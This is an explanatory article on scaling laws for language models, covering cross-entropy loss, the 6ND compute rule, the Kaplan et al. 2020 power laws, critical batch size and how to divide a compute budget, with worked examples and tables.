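# Scaling laws for language models and the cost of fine-tuning

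## Loss, parameters, tokens, compute and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. How well it does this depends on the size of the model, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount of arithmetic used in training, called compute. The relationship is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and use it to predict the performance of larger ones before training them. The best-known scaling laws come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (January 2020), who found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that prediction error falls smoothly as size, data and compute grow, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

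The finding, which came mostly from researchers at OpenAI, gave developers a reason to build ever larger models. Larger models cost more to train, study and fine-tune. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a new purpose.

### Next-token prediction and the loss

Language models process text as tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their training text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, contained 16.2 billion words or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens in a model's training.

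At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if a text begins "The committee approved the" and continues "new budget yesterday", the loss after "approved the" depends on the probability the model gave to "new". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the loss for a whole text as the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

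| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| new | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| budget | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| yesterday | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Average | | 1.535 |

The average, 1.535, is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is 4.64, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.64 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

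Researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training; Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens. The loss also depends on how the vocabulary splits the text, since a long token is harder to guess than a single letter. Losses per token from different vocabularies are therefore comparable only after conversion to a common unit such as the byte. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), an ordinary token covers about 4.56 bytes of text on average, so the loss of 1.535 per token would be 0.34 per byte. The loss measures only how well a model predicts text, not how many tasks it solves, though Raschka finds it striking how well the loss still tracks the perceived usefulness of models.

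### Parameters and training compute

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts to lower the loss. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters in a standard transformer as N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. By this formula, a transformer with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion parameters.

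This count leaves out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trends came out cleaner. Leaving them out makes little difference for the 48-layer model, where they would add under 6%. But in a two-layer model of width 128, which they also trained, the tables hold about sixteen times as many parameters as everything else.

Training compute, C, is the total number of additions and multiplications in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A simple rule gives it to good accuracy. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product goes into a running sum. That is two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so as to lower the loss. For each layer it needs two calculations, each about as large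 as the forward one: the first yields the corrections to the layer's own parameters, and the second carries the error signal back to the layer before. That makes four more operations, and six in all:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gets the same factor of six by counting the operations in the matrix products. The backward pass takes only approximately twice as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, puts the ratio at 1:1 for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass a signal to, and at up to 3:1 when training batches are very small.

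OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11 = 3.15×10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14×10^23. Because such numbers are unwieldy, Kaplan and colleagues measure compute in PF-days. One PF-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 3,650 PF-days. An A100, a common data-centre chip of the early 2020s, has a peak speed of roughly 0.3×10^15 operations a second and might reach half of that in practice. At that lower speed, a thousand A100s would take about 24 days to train GPT-3.

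The 6ND rule omits part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, because that part depends on text length rather than N. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of total compute in the models it covers. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of omitted to counted compute is the context length (the number of tokens the model takes in at once) divided by twelve times the model's width. For a width of 1,600, the ratio is 5% at their usual context of 1,024 tokens but would be more than 500% at 100,000 tokens, so 6ND badly understates the compute needed to train narrow models on very long texts.

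Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, need another adjustment because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Compute estimates usually count only these active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) does so for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, and estimates its compute at 1.3×10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. The same table lists Qwen3-8B, an ordinary (dense) model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7×10^24 FLOP. Compute alone is a poor guide to a model's size, since Qwen3-8B used over five times the compute of GPT-3 with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

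The rule has even entered regulation. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, offers 6ND as one way for developers to estimate whether a model crosses the Act's compute thresholds, and accepts an error of 30%. (Its footnote on when to ignore attention seems to garble the source. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length, where Kaplan and colleagues compare the width. Practically every language model would pass the Commission's version.)

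### Power laws and the irreducible loss

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In the 2020 fit, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The arithmetic is easier with an invented law in which every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.8. If a model with 1 million parameters has a loss of 4.00, one with 10 million has 3.20, one with 100 million has 2.56 and one with a billion has 2.05. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before (0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51). Under this law, halving the loss requires a model nearly 1,300 times as large.

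The formula is L = (x₀/x)^α, where x is the quantity that grows, x₀ is a constant and α is the exponent, here 0.097. Taking logarithms gives log L = α log x₀ − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α. On a chart with logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal factors, so every tenfold increase in x lowers the line by the same amount. Papers on scaling plot their results on such axes because a straight row of points suggests a power law, and extending the line gives a prediction.

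The line cannot go down forever, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She tossed the coin and it came up", even a perfect model can only give "heads" and "tails" a probability of about one half each, so its average loss at that point is 0.69. The average of this unavoidable uncertainty over all text is the entropy of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that the loss of any model is exactly the entropy of the next token given its context, plus a term for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call these two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss, and fit L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where L∞ is the irreducible loss.

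Adding a floor to the loss makes the line curve. In the table below, the second column continues the invented law, and the third multiplies only the part of the loss above a floor of 1.5 by the same factor of 0.8.

| Parameters | Pure power law | Power law plus a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 million | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| 100 million | 2.56 | 3.10 |
| 1 billion | 2.05 | 2.78 |
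| 1 trillion | 1.05 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.54 | 1.84 |

With the floor, the first tenfold step multiplies the loss by 0.875 and the last by 0.956, so the curve flattens as it nears 1.5. Over the first four rows, though, the values in the third column lie so close to a straight line on log-log axes that a little measurement noise would hide the bend. A pure power law can fit such data very well and still be wrong far outside the range. Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws, while noting that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Henighan and colleagues wrote later that year that even the largest language models did not yet give a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

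For images, Henighan and colleagues could estimate the irreducible loss. Their fit for pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels is L = 3.12 + (N/80)^−0.24, where N is the number of parameters and 3.12 is the irreducible loss. Going from a million parameters to a billion lowers the total loss only from about 3.22 to 3.14, but it cuts the reducible part by a factor of five, from 0.10 to 0.02. They also found some evidence that this small improvement is useful. When they fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures, the classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even where the original loss had levelled off.

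Reading the fitted floor as the entropy of the data assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data exactly. In at least one case, a floor appeared that entropy does not explain. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that learn to reconstruct the internal signals of a language model. An arbitrarily large network could in principle do this perfectly, but the fits were still substantially worse without an irreducible term.

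### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters and is trained to predict the next token over a large body of text. This stage produces a base model, and it is the stage that most scaling laws describe. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset, such as questions with good answers or documents from one profession. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

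A research group pretrains when no existing model will do, or when it needs to control everything that went into one. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes an example on a modest scale. Its five Romanian-first models range from 160 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. By the 6ND rule, the largest took about 55 PF-days, about 1/67 of the compute used for GPT-3. Groups fine-tune for nearly everything else, such as adapting a model to a task, making it follow instructions, or seeing how a particular kind of training changes its behaviour. They need access to the parameters of someone else's pretrained model, or at least to a service that will fine-tune it for them.

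*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 6 × N × tokens to estimate compute for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The number of fine-tuning tokens is the number of examples times their average length times the number of passes over them, so ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each, repeated three times, make 15 million tokens. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 on these, which means changing every parameter, would take about 0.18 PF-days, one twenty-thousandth of its pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, takes more compute per token, 8N to 10N by the same paper's estimate, because the model must first generate the answers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training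 compute, and most fine-tuning uses less. Compute per token and the memory needed to hold the model both rise in proportion to N, and memory is often the harder limit.

### Power laws before 2020

Research on power laws in machine learning predates the work of Kaplan and colleagues. Statistical theory from the early 1990s predicted that error would fall as a power of the amount of training data, commonly with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill published results on a word-choice task that appear to follow a power law in the size of the training text.

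Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the first broad test of scaling laws in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger portions of a dataset, and searched for the best model size at each step. The work used roughly fifty years of GPU time. They found power laws in all four fields, but with much shallower slopes than theory had predicted. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was −0.066. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much at the theoretical −0.5.

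Hestness and colleagues also compared network designs. Two different kinds of network for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, and changing the design moved the line up or down without altering its slope. If that holds generally, a better architecture gives a one-time gain, and only more data and larger models keep the loss falling. They found nothing that changed the exponent, though something still might.

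Earlier studies had measured how error changes with the amount of data, adjusting model size to suit. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) put both into a single formula. At its core, error equals a/n^α + b/m^β + c, where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. Increasing only the model size or only the data therefore helps until the other term dominates. To test whether small experiments could predict large ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the full data. Predictions for the larger configurations were off by 4.5% on average for ImageNet, a standard image collection, and by 0.5% for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

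They used the same formula to work out how to reach a given error with the least compute, taking compute as proportional to m × n. Compute is lowest when a 1% increase in data would reduce the error as much as a 1% increase in parameters. They did not test this on large language models. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters and a training text of 100 million words, while the experiments that Kaplan and colleagues published four months later used up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens.

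## Kaplan et al. 2020: how loss falls with parameters, data and compute

To measure how loss depends on scale, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They trained the models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from WebText2, their collection of Reddit-linked pages. Most runs used a context of 1,024 tokens. They also varied depth, width and other aspects of the models' shape to see whether anything besides size affected loss.

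Each training step runs the model on a batch of text and adjusts its parameters slightly to predict that batch better. In most runs, a batch held 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens, and training lasted 250,000 steps. That comes to 131 billion tokens, so a model with the full dataset went through it nearly six times. In the 2020 laws for data, D therefore counts distinct text, however often a model rereads it. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, rose during the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

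When Kaplan and colleagues counted the embedding tables in N, the loss seemed to depend on both N and the number of layers, with models of different depths on separate curves. When they left the tables out, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. This is likely because an embedding table grows with a model's width but not its depth, so a wide, shallow model has a larger share of its parameters in the table than a narrow, deep one of the same total size.

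Researchers still disagree about whether to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes a bias in the 2020 coefficients to the combination of omitted embeddings and small models, and recommends counting all parameters. *Predictable Scale* (2025) favors leaving embeddings out, because the two counts did about equally well near the fitted data but omitting embeddings gave better predictions further away. The choice greatly affects some conclusions. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small two-layer transformers gave roughly the 2020 answer on how to divide compute when the count omitted embeddings, and roughly the answer of a 2022 correction when it included them.

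### The three laws

Each law describes what happens when one factor limits the model and the others are plentiful:

- L(N) = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of non-embedding parameters
- L(D) = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset
- L(C_min) = (3.1×10^8 / C_min)^0.050, where C_min is compute in PF-days

For the first law, Kaplan and colleagues trained each model on all of WebText2 until its loss had nearly stopped falling. For the second, they trained one model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280 (about 700 million parameters) on portions of the dataset, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped improving. For the third, they compared models of every size and picked the one with the lowest loss at each level of compute. C_min is the compute a run would have needed with very small batches, which is less than it used.

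The exponents are small, so large increases in scale buy modest reductions in loss.

| Factor | Loss falls, for twice as much | Loss falls, for ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | about a million times |

A 5% reduction in loss is still useful. By the first law, going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.38 to 2.25, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 9.3% to 10.5%. The constants matter less than the exponents. The constant 8.8×10^13 is the number of parameters at which the predicted loss would be 1 nat, and it would change with a different vocabulary.

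The evidence for the laws is uneven. The runs span six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, which is enough for the loss to halve within each range. The data law is based on only a little over two orders of magnitude, so the figure of 1,500 is an extrapolation. It also comes from a single model of 700 million parameters, whose size would at some point limit its performance however much text it had.

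Kaplan and colleagues tried several other curves, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted visibly better. They left one-layer models out of the parameter and compute fits, partly because the step from one layer to two causes a bump in the compute data. They also left the largest models out of the parameter fit because these had not finished converging, though including them changed the fitted values only slightly. For a model with 3 million parameters, loss varied by around 0.05 from run to run. This is much smaller than the improvement from doubling a model's size, but large enough to hide smaller differences between single runs.

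### The critical batch size and C_min

The compute law needs a correction because most runs used the same batch size, and no single batch size is efficient for all of them. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explained why in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. A batch is a sample of the training text, so an update computed from it is a noisy estimate of the update computed from the whole text. When the batch is very small, the noise dominates, so doubling the batch makes each update about twice as useful, and training needs half as many steps for the same total amount of text. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already nearly exact, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic per step for almost no benefit. The critical batch size lies at the transition between the two.

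They summarised the trade-off in a formula:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss and E is the amount of data processed on the way. S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values of each, and the critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Suppose that reaching some loss takes at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, which makes the critical batch size 1 million tokens. The formula then gives these combinations:

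| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute. Many chips can work on one batch in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, so a developer who wants to finish sooner will choose a larger batch and use more compute. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. Its central quantity, a measure of the noise in the updates, predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten.

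Kaplan and colleagues found that the same formula fitted transformers. They measured the critical batch size at many values of the loss for two models of different size, and it depended on the loss alone:

B_crit = 2×10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

The critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. It is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and about 1.1 million at a loss of 3. The fixed batch of 524,000 tokens was therefore wastefully large for the weakest models, but below the critical size for the best ones. The compute corrected for this is C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit), where B is the actual batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run that ended at a loss of 4 could have reached it with about a third of the compute, and a run that ended at 3 with about two thirds.

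Since the smallest runs wasted the most, correcting for the waste flattens the line and lowers the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. With a tenfold increase in compute, the loss falls by 12% under the first exponent and 11% under the second. The difference is much larger over a long extrapolation, where halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute under the first exponent and about a million times under the second. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the corrected law for predictions.

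Later experiments support the finding that the critical batch size hardly depends on model size, but not the claim that it depends on the loss. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. By their fits, doubling model size raises the critical batch size by about 6% when the data stays the same, and by about 39% when the data doubles too. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens. Dependence on data is easy to confuse with dependence on loss, because a model trained on more text usually has a lower loss.

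The trade-off formula implies that a larger batch always needs more text to reach a given loss, so the most efficient batch would be a single example. In practice, very small batches do worse, though Bergsma and colleagues found that the formula fitted their runs decently at ordinary batch sizes. It fails more seriously under a learning-rate schedule that many developers now use, in which the rate stays constant for most of training and falls only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that during the constant phase a larger batch needs more text only down to a certain loss, and needs less text to reach losses below that.

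In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes for each copy. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, following a similar pattern in both models. The noise measure that McCandlish and colleagues had proposed as a substitute that required less compute underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. This criticism does not apply to the 2020 laws, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly. But C_min depends on a formula that later research has revised, so the compute exponent is less certain than the parameter exponent.

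### Parameters and data together

The separate laws do not cover a model that is short of both parameters and data. For this case Kaplan and colleagues fitted a joint formula:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4×10^13 and D_c = 1.8×10^13. They differ a little from the constants in the separate laws because they come from a single fit to all the runs. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, which leaves a power law in N. With an unlimited model the first term vanishes, which leaves a power law in D. Otherwise the larger term dominates, as in the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, although this one has no constant for the irreducible loss. The formula gives these losses:

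| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.65 | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 3.48 | 2.79 | 2.42 | 2.32 |

Making the model a hundred times as large lowers the loss only from 3.65 to 3.48 with 100 million tokens, but from 3.30 to 2.42 with 10 billion. In the top row, a model with 10 million parameters gains almost nothing from data beyond the first billion tokens.

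Kaplan and colleagues chose this formula to meet three requirements. A change of vocabulary should only rescale the loss. When either parameters or data are unlimited, the formula should reduce to the separate law for the other. When data is plentiful, the penalty for having a finite amount should shrink in proportion to 1/D, as the variance of an average does when the sample grows. They conceded that the theoretical support for the third requirement was much weaker, and they relied mainly on how well the formula fit their measurements.

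The formula also predicts overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to other text. The penalty, measured as a percentage of the loss with unlimited data, depends only on the ratio N^0.74/D. A model eight times as large therefore needs roughly five times the data to keep the penalty the same. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that D must be at least 5,000 × N^0.74 to hold the penalty to about 2%, which they took as the random variation between runs. For a billion parameters that is 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of WebText2. Only their largest models overfitted the full dataset, and only mildly. A developer can use this rule to estimate how much text a model needs if it is to train to convergence. For a fixed compute budget, however, they recommended stopping well short of convergence.

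### Learning curves and sample efficiency

A third formula describes how the loss falls during training when there is enough data:

L(N, S_min) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S_min)^0.76

Here N_c is 6.5×10^13 and S_c is 2,100. S_min is the number of steps the run would have needed with very large batches, which corrects the step count for batch size much as C_min corrects the compute. The first term is the loss that a model of size N approaches if it trains indefinitely. The second is the remaining excess loss, which shrinks by a factor of almost six with each tenfold increase in steps.

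For a model of 100 million parameters, the formula gives a loss of 3.11 after 10,000 steps and 2.86 after 100,000, with a limit of 2.80. A model of a billion parameters reaches 2.65 after 10,000 steps, which is below the smaller model's limit. The second term does not contain N, so the curves for all model sizes have the same shape and differ only in the level they approach. Researchers can therefore roughly forecast a run's final loss from its early part, though the formula fits poorly at the very beginning.

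Larger models learn more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of almost 100 between the smallest model that could reach it and a very large one. Larger models still need more data to reach their own best loss without overfitting. Each token also takes more compute in a larger model, so the saving in compute is much smaller than the saving in text.

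The compute law can be checked against the learning-curve law and the formula for the critical batch size, which together predict a compute exponent of 1/(1/0.76 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.077), or about 0.052. The directly measured value was 0.050. Because both numbers come from the same set of experiments, their agreement shows that the formulas are consistent with one another, but it is not independent evidence that they hold at larger scales.

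A more recent law treats the number of steps and the batch size separately. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, models the loss as E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ, where E is the irreducible loss, N is the model size, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps and the other letters are fitted constants. Under this law, the best batch size grows with the amount of data, and a batch of one is no longer optimal. But on one of two collections of training runs, the fit put E at almost zero, which cannot be right for natural language. Schaipp concludes that the formula does not yet capture the effect of model size perfectly.

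### Depth, width and architecture

A model's shape affected its loss much less than its size did. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Changing the number of attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another) or the width of the layers' internal networks also had little effect. A developer could therefore choose a shape that suited the hardware and concentrate on size.

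By the 2020 exponent, lowering the loss by 3% through size alone takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. A model shape that raises the loss by 3% is therefore a serious mistake, even if the difference barely shows on a chart that covers six orders of magnitude.

Later studies of model shape mostly agree with Kaplan et al. when the proportions are moderate. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters in a range of shapes. For a standard transformer, going from 16 layers to 32 while narrowing the model to match raised the loss only from 2.759 to 2.782. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a clearer difference at 1 billion parameters, where a 36-layer model was consistently better than a 9-layer one. The two findings are compatible. If the layers have standard proportions, the 9-layer model's width is about 340 times its depth, far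 outside the range that Wang and colleagues tested. The 36-layer model is close to the shapes that worked well for their standard transformers.

The weak effect of depth may be specific to the standard design. Wang and colleagues also tested two newer ways of passing information between layers, and models using either one kept improving as they became deeper and narrower. With one of them, called HC, loss fell from 2.729 at 16 layers to 2.699 at 32.

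Shape also seems to matter more once a model is fine-tuned. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained and fine-tuned more than 200 configurations with between 5 million and 30 billion parameters. They confirmed that pretraining loss depends strongly on size and only weakly on shape. But among models of broadly similar size, the close relationship between size and performance largely disappeared after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. In one pair, a 12-layer model had the better pretraining loss, but a 32-layer model did better on the tasks. By making models deeper and narrower, Tay and colleagues matched the quality of standard ones with half the parameters and 40% faster training. These were encoder-decoder models, which use one network to read the input and another to write the output, so the results may not apply exactly to models like GPT. They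 still show that pretraining loss can be an unreliable guide to which of two similar models is worth fine-tuning.

The type of network affected the loss more than its proportions did. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later tokens, presumably because a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in its context while an LSTM has only its summary. The transformers' loss kept falling as a power law in the token's position. Kaplan and colleagues also tested transformers that use the same parameters repeatedly. These performed slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than those using the same compute.

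### Other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the trend held for text other than WebText2, the training data. Without further training, they ran the same models on two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a general archive of web pages. Loss was higher on these datasets, but it fell with model size at nearly the same rate, so the gap stayed roughly constant and grew only very slowly as the models improved.

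A model's performance on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2. Its depth made no difference, nor did its stage of training. A large model partway through training did about as well on books as a smaller, finished model with the same WebText2 loss. The one exception among the models of about 1.5 billion parameters was a 12-layer model whose loss on one of the book collections began to rise during training. Kaplan and colleagues called this surprising and had not seen it in other experiments.

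Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss means better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

### Caveats in the 2020 paper

The most general of the paper's several caveats is that Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain any of the laws. They found the scaling with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and wrote that without a theory it was hard to tell when the laws could be trusted.

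Several explanations have since appeared. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, proposes that a language model has to represent many more features than its width allows, so the features interfere with one another. This interference adds a part to the loss that is inversely proportional to the width. Liu also proposes that the layers reduce error mainly by averaging, as a group of separate models would. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested something similar as a possible reason why depth matters so little. But a theory can yield a power law and still be wrong. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) notes in its survey of such theories that similar power laws can come from different statistical or computational limits.

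The joint formula also fitted poorly when data was scarcest. On the smallest subset, about 22 million tokens, a model went through all the text in 40 steps and began to overfit very early. Kaplan and colleagues had not tuned their regularisation, the techniques that discourage overfitting. They used only dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, and kept it at 10% for every model and dataset. Better regularisation could reduce the penalty for a small dataset, and they acknowledged that this might change the results qualitatively as well as quantitatively.

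Kaplan et al. were not especially confident in their formula for the critical batch size at losses far outside the measured range. They also warned that they might have overlooked a setting with an important effect on scaling. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) examine this problem in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research. They conclude that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law and the advice that follows from it.

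The learning rate was one such setting. The best rate depends on the length of the run, and a short run may do better with a higher rate. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the rate but did not try higher rates for runs that stopped before convergence. If those runs ended with a higher loss than necessary, the results would understate what a short run can achieve.

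## The first predictions from the laws, 2020 to 2021: larger models, GPT-3 and an expected limit

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues used the learning-curve law, which gives the loss for either choice, to find the best option, and the result strongly favoured large models. It also implied that their laws would contradict each other at a scale that OpenAI came close to reaching within four months.

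### Dividing a compute budget

In these scaling laws, training at the critical batch size B uses compute C = 6 × N × B × S, where N is the number of parameters and S is the number of steps. If C is fixed, a larger model trains for fewer steps. The predicted loss is (N_c/N)^0.077, the lowest loss a model of that size can reach, plus (S_c/S)^0.76, the extra loss from stopping early.

Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the steps by 1% to keep compute the same. The first term falls by 0.077% and the second rises by 0.76%. At the best size the two changes cancel, so the second term is about a tenth of the first (0.077/0.76). A run should therefore stop when its loss is about 10% above the converged value, whatever the compute budget.

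Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers typically trained models to within about 2% of the converged loss. They calculated that stopping much earlier, at 10% above the converged loss, would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many steps and 65% less compute.

Because the two terms keep a fixed ratio, N and S each grow as a power of the falling loss, and so does B, by the critical-batch formula. N grows as L^(−1/0.077), B as L^(−1/0.21) and S as L^(−1/0.76). Their product, C, grows as L to the power −(13.0 + 4.8 + 1.3), or −19.1. Dividing each part by the total gives N ∝ C^0.68, B ∝ C^0.25 and S ∝ C^0.07. (The paper gives 0.71 for the first, from a slightly higher compute exponent.) Kaplan and colleagues also measured the exponents directly, by finding the best model size at each level of compute:

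- parameters grow as C^0.73
- batch size grows as C^0.24
- steps grow as C^0.03
- tokens, which are batch size times steps, grow as C^0.27

Ten times the compute is therefore enough to train a model about five times as large on about twice the data. The table uses the paper's constants. Compute here means C_min, and a run at the critical batch size uses twice that.

| Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Minimum steps |
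|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 | 5,400 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 | 6,200 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 | 6,600 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 0.2 | 7,100 |

The number of training steps in the table barely changes, and Kaplan and colleagues thought the true exponent for steps might be zero. This helped anyone with many chips, since nearly all the extra data could go into larger batches, which chips can process in parallel. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model takes less compute to run after training.

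*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) summed up its advice as "Big models may be more important than big data." That advice depends heavily on how well a model can perform after a short training run, and the paper's learning rates may have been poorly tuned for short runs. A 2022 study estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.50, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* supports that estimate.

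### The expected limit

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends deviating from a straight line at the largest values of compute, data or model size. They expected larger models to perform better and to learn more from each token, but said that the curves must level off eventually because natural language has some entropy.

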